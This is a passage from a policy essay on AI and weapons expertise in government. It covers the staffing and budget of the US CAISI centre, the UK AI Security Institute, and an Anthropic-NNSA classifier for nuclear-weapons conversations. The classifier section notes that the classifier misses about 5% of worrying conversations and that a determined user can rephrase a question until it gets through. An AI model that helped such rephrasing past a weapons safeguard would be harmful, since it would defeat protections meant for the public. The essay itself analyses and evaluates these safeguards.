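CAISI had just over 20 staff in 2025, with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. One interviewee for the surge report called it the government's leading group on AI assessment. Some staff have left since then, and no newer figure seems to be public. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

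The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent agency has filled in since.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the top Tech Force salary, that would pay for 50 people, with nothing left for computers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for more support for it.

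In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. By November, two former officials said the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

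The critics have the stronger case as long as outsiders can't see the results. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. The centre still publishes some work, and its parent agency, NIST, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, the extra help that people get from an AI model. That guidance could be very useful to people who run trials with beginners, but it can't replace the findings on a particular model.

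The centre can also borrow expertise from companies. In October, Scale AI published a test called DualChem, which should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Chemical weapons get much less attention than pandemics, so the test addresses a gap. But Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, so someone without ties to an AI developer should check the questions and the scoring.

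### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can recruit AI specialists. By its own account, it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year by mid-2026. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and companies let it test models before release. This access partly answers the objection that governments can't match company salaries, because the institute's researchers can examine models from several rival companies, which they couldn't do at any one of them.

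A pilot scheme also let the institute hire specialists faster while keeping interviews and oversight, Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He still sees obstacles, such as security clearances that exclude experts who haven't lived in Britain for long, and rigid promotion rules. Hiding candidates' names to prevent bias can also make it harder to spot somebody well known in a very small field.

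The evidence of results is mixed. The institute publishes findings, including the comparison of AI models with human experts at rescuing failed biology experiments. It says it supports companies' safety decisions, but outsiders usually can't tell which decisions it changed. Wallich and a colleague also developed AI training that reached more than 400 civil servants, which shows demand but not what people learned or did differently afterwards.

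In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The lab would be one of the few institutions designed to employ people from both fields. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide it with up to £200 million in resources (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026).

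The companies' contribution could give the lab access it would struggle to buy. It could also make the lab reluctant to criticise them, especially if they can withdraw the resources at short notice. A published agreement that fixes the contribution for several years and gives the lab the final say over what it publishes would remove much of that worry. The institute faces a milder version of the same problem because it needs the companies' cooperation while calls for regulation increase, as Taylor (2026) points out in *The UK's AI Security Institute*.

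### Losing the weapons specialists

Hiring AI specialists does little good if the people who understand weapons leave. In February 2025 the US Energy Department dismissed hundreds of National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) employees, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed closing the Homeland Security office that counters weapons of mass destruction and dividing its tasks among other agencies.

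We can't tell from either event exactly how much expertise the government lost. Most of the NNSA staff could return, and an office's specialists may do the same work elsewhere after a reorganisation. But one interviewee for the surge report described a continuing loss of people who know both AI and biology. The Department of Homeland Security also hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since left. A public count of CBRN specialists by agency, before and after the cuts, would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing sensitive details of their work.

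### How Anthropic and the NNSA shared a secret

Anthropic and the NNSA found a way to use nuclear secrets in a commercial product without giving the company most of those secrets. FAS cites their partnership as a good example for others. Anthropic described the work in August 2025, and it went roughly like this:

1. NNSA specialists tested Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting to see what the models knew about nuclear weapons.
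2. The specialists wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation from a harmless one about, say, nuclear medicine or energy policy. They kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed them to share it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two kinds.
4. Anthropic wrote a few hundred artificial conversations to test it, because the company didn't want to hand over its users' private ones.
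5. The NNSA checked the results against its own judgment, and the company adjusted the classifier.

In the reported test, the classifier caught about 95% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then began using it on part of Claude's real traffic. Few of the other measures have produced such a concrete result, and this one directly addresses the problem that neither side has all the necessary knowledge.

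The test was small, however. Suppose the classifier had correctly passed 300 harmless conversations in a row. If its true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of that happening is:

(1 − f)³⁰⁰

If the false-alarm rate f were 1%, the chance of a perfect score on 300 conversations would be about 5%, so a perfect score can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. On a service with millions of conversations a day, that could mean tens of thousands of false alarms. The 5% that the classifier missed also matters, because a determined user can rephrase a question until it gets through. The test measured only how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much harder it makes building a bomb.

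Outsiders can check very little of this. They can read Anthropic's figures but not the list of warning signs, which has to stay private because it would teach people how to avoid detection. The NNSA's involvement partly addresses the complaint that companies judge their own products, because government specialists helped decide what counts as dangerous. It would help further if a third group with security clearances, perhaps at a national laboratory, wrote its own test conversations and published only the scores.

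The method might work for chemical weapons, where governments also know more than they can say. But it depends on goodwill, which neither side can assume after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026.

### Companies that hire weapons specialists

AI companies have also started to recruit people with this knowledge. The BBC reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was looking for a specialist in chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with at least five years' experience in defending against them. OpenAI was advertising for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at up to $455,000 a year, more than twice the top Tech Force salary.

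Hiring former government experts is the fastest way for AI companies to fill the gap. Someone who has worked on chemical defence can start within weeks and tell engineers which answers would help an attacker and which are in any textbook. But people who leave government normally lose access to new secrets, so their knowledge of who is seeking weapons will soon be out of date. They also still can't share the secrets they already know with their colleagues.

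The country may not gain much either when a company hires a specialist from a defence laboratory, because the number of specialists stays the same and the government has one fewer person to check the company's claims. The best counterargument is that the specialist may protect more people at the company, where a better safeguard affects every user at once. Britain's AI Security Institute competes for the same people, and in summer 2026 it was recruiting a manager for its chemical and biological work (*Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*). Secondments, in which someone spends a year at the company and then returns, would suit both sides better than a permanent move, if conflict-of-interest rules allowed them.

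### Degrees, retraining and exercises

Universities could train people in both fields from the start, but a joint degree would take as long to produce graduates as any other new degree, and the graduates would still need clearances and time to learn how an agency works. I know of no study that compares the careers of these graduates with those of people who studied only one field. A joint degree is probably still worthwhile for building the profession over decades, since the weapons side changes slowly, but it won't help with the models of the next few years.

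Retraining mid-career specialists is quicker, especially if they already know about weapons and need to learn about AI. A virologist can learn in a few months what a benchmark measures and how a safeguard fails, but an AI engineer would need years in a laboratory to learn which steps beginners get wrong, because so much of that knowledge is tacit. The same is probably true of officers who have worked in nuclear command. Short courses should therefore recruit mainly from weapons-related fields, where people may already have security clearances.

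The applications for the Institute for Security and Technology's course show that people want such training, but there is much less evidence that it works. An organiser could test this cheaply by giving participants a problem before and after the course, and giving the same problem to applicants who narrowly missed a place. The problem could be, for example, how far to trust an alarm from two warning systems that make some of the same mistakes.

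Academics' lack of access is less of an obstacle to retraining than to research, because a teacher can use public models to explain how evaluation works. Researchers need more access, but the laboratory trial with beginners showed that independent researchers can get models with the safety filters off. Britain's institute offers outside teams more than £15 million in grants, and its American counterpart has invited guest researchers (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*).

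Shared exercises are the quickest of the three. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to rehearse an AI security incident. This work led to a guide to sharing information about such incidents, published the following January, but nobody has shown that people who took part respond better to a real incident. Universities would make good hosts, because rival companies may speak more freely there than in front of a regulator.

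An agency could also test the Reserve Corps with an exercise before Congress pays for it. The agency could recruit 50 volunteers who already have clearances and call them without warning one weekday morning. It could then record how many reach a secure building within three days, which of the eight groups they come from, and how many employers refuse to let them leave work.
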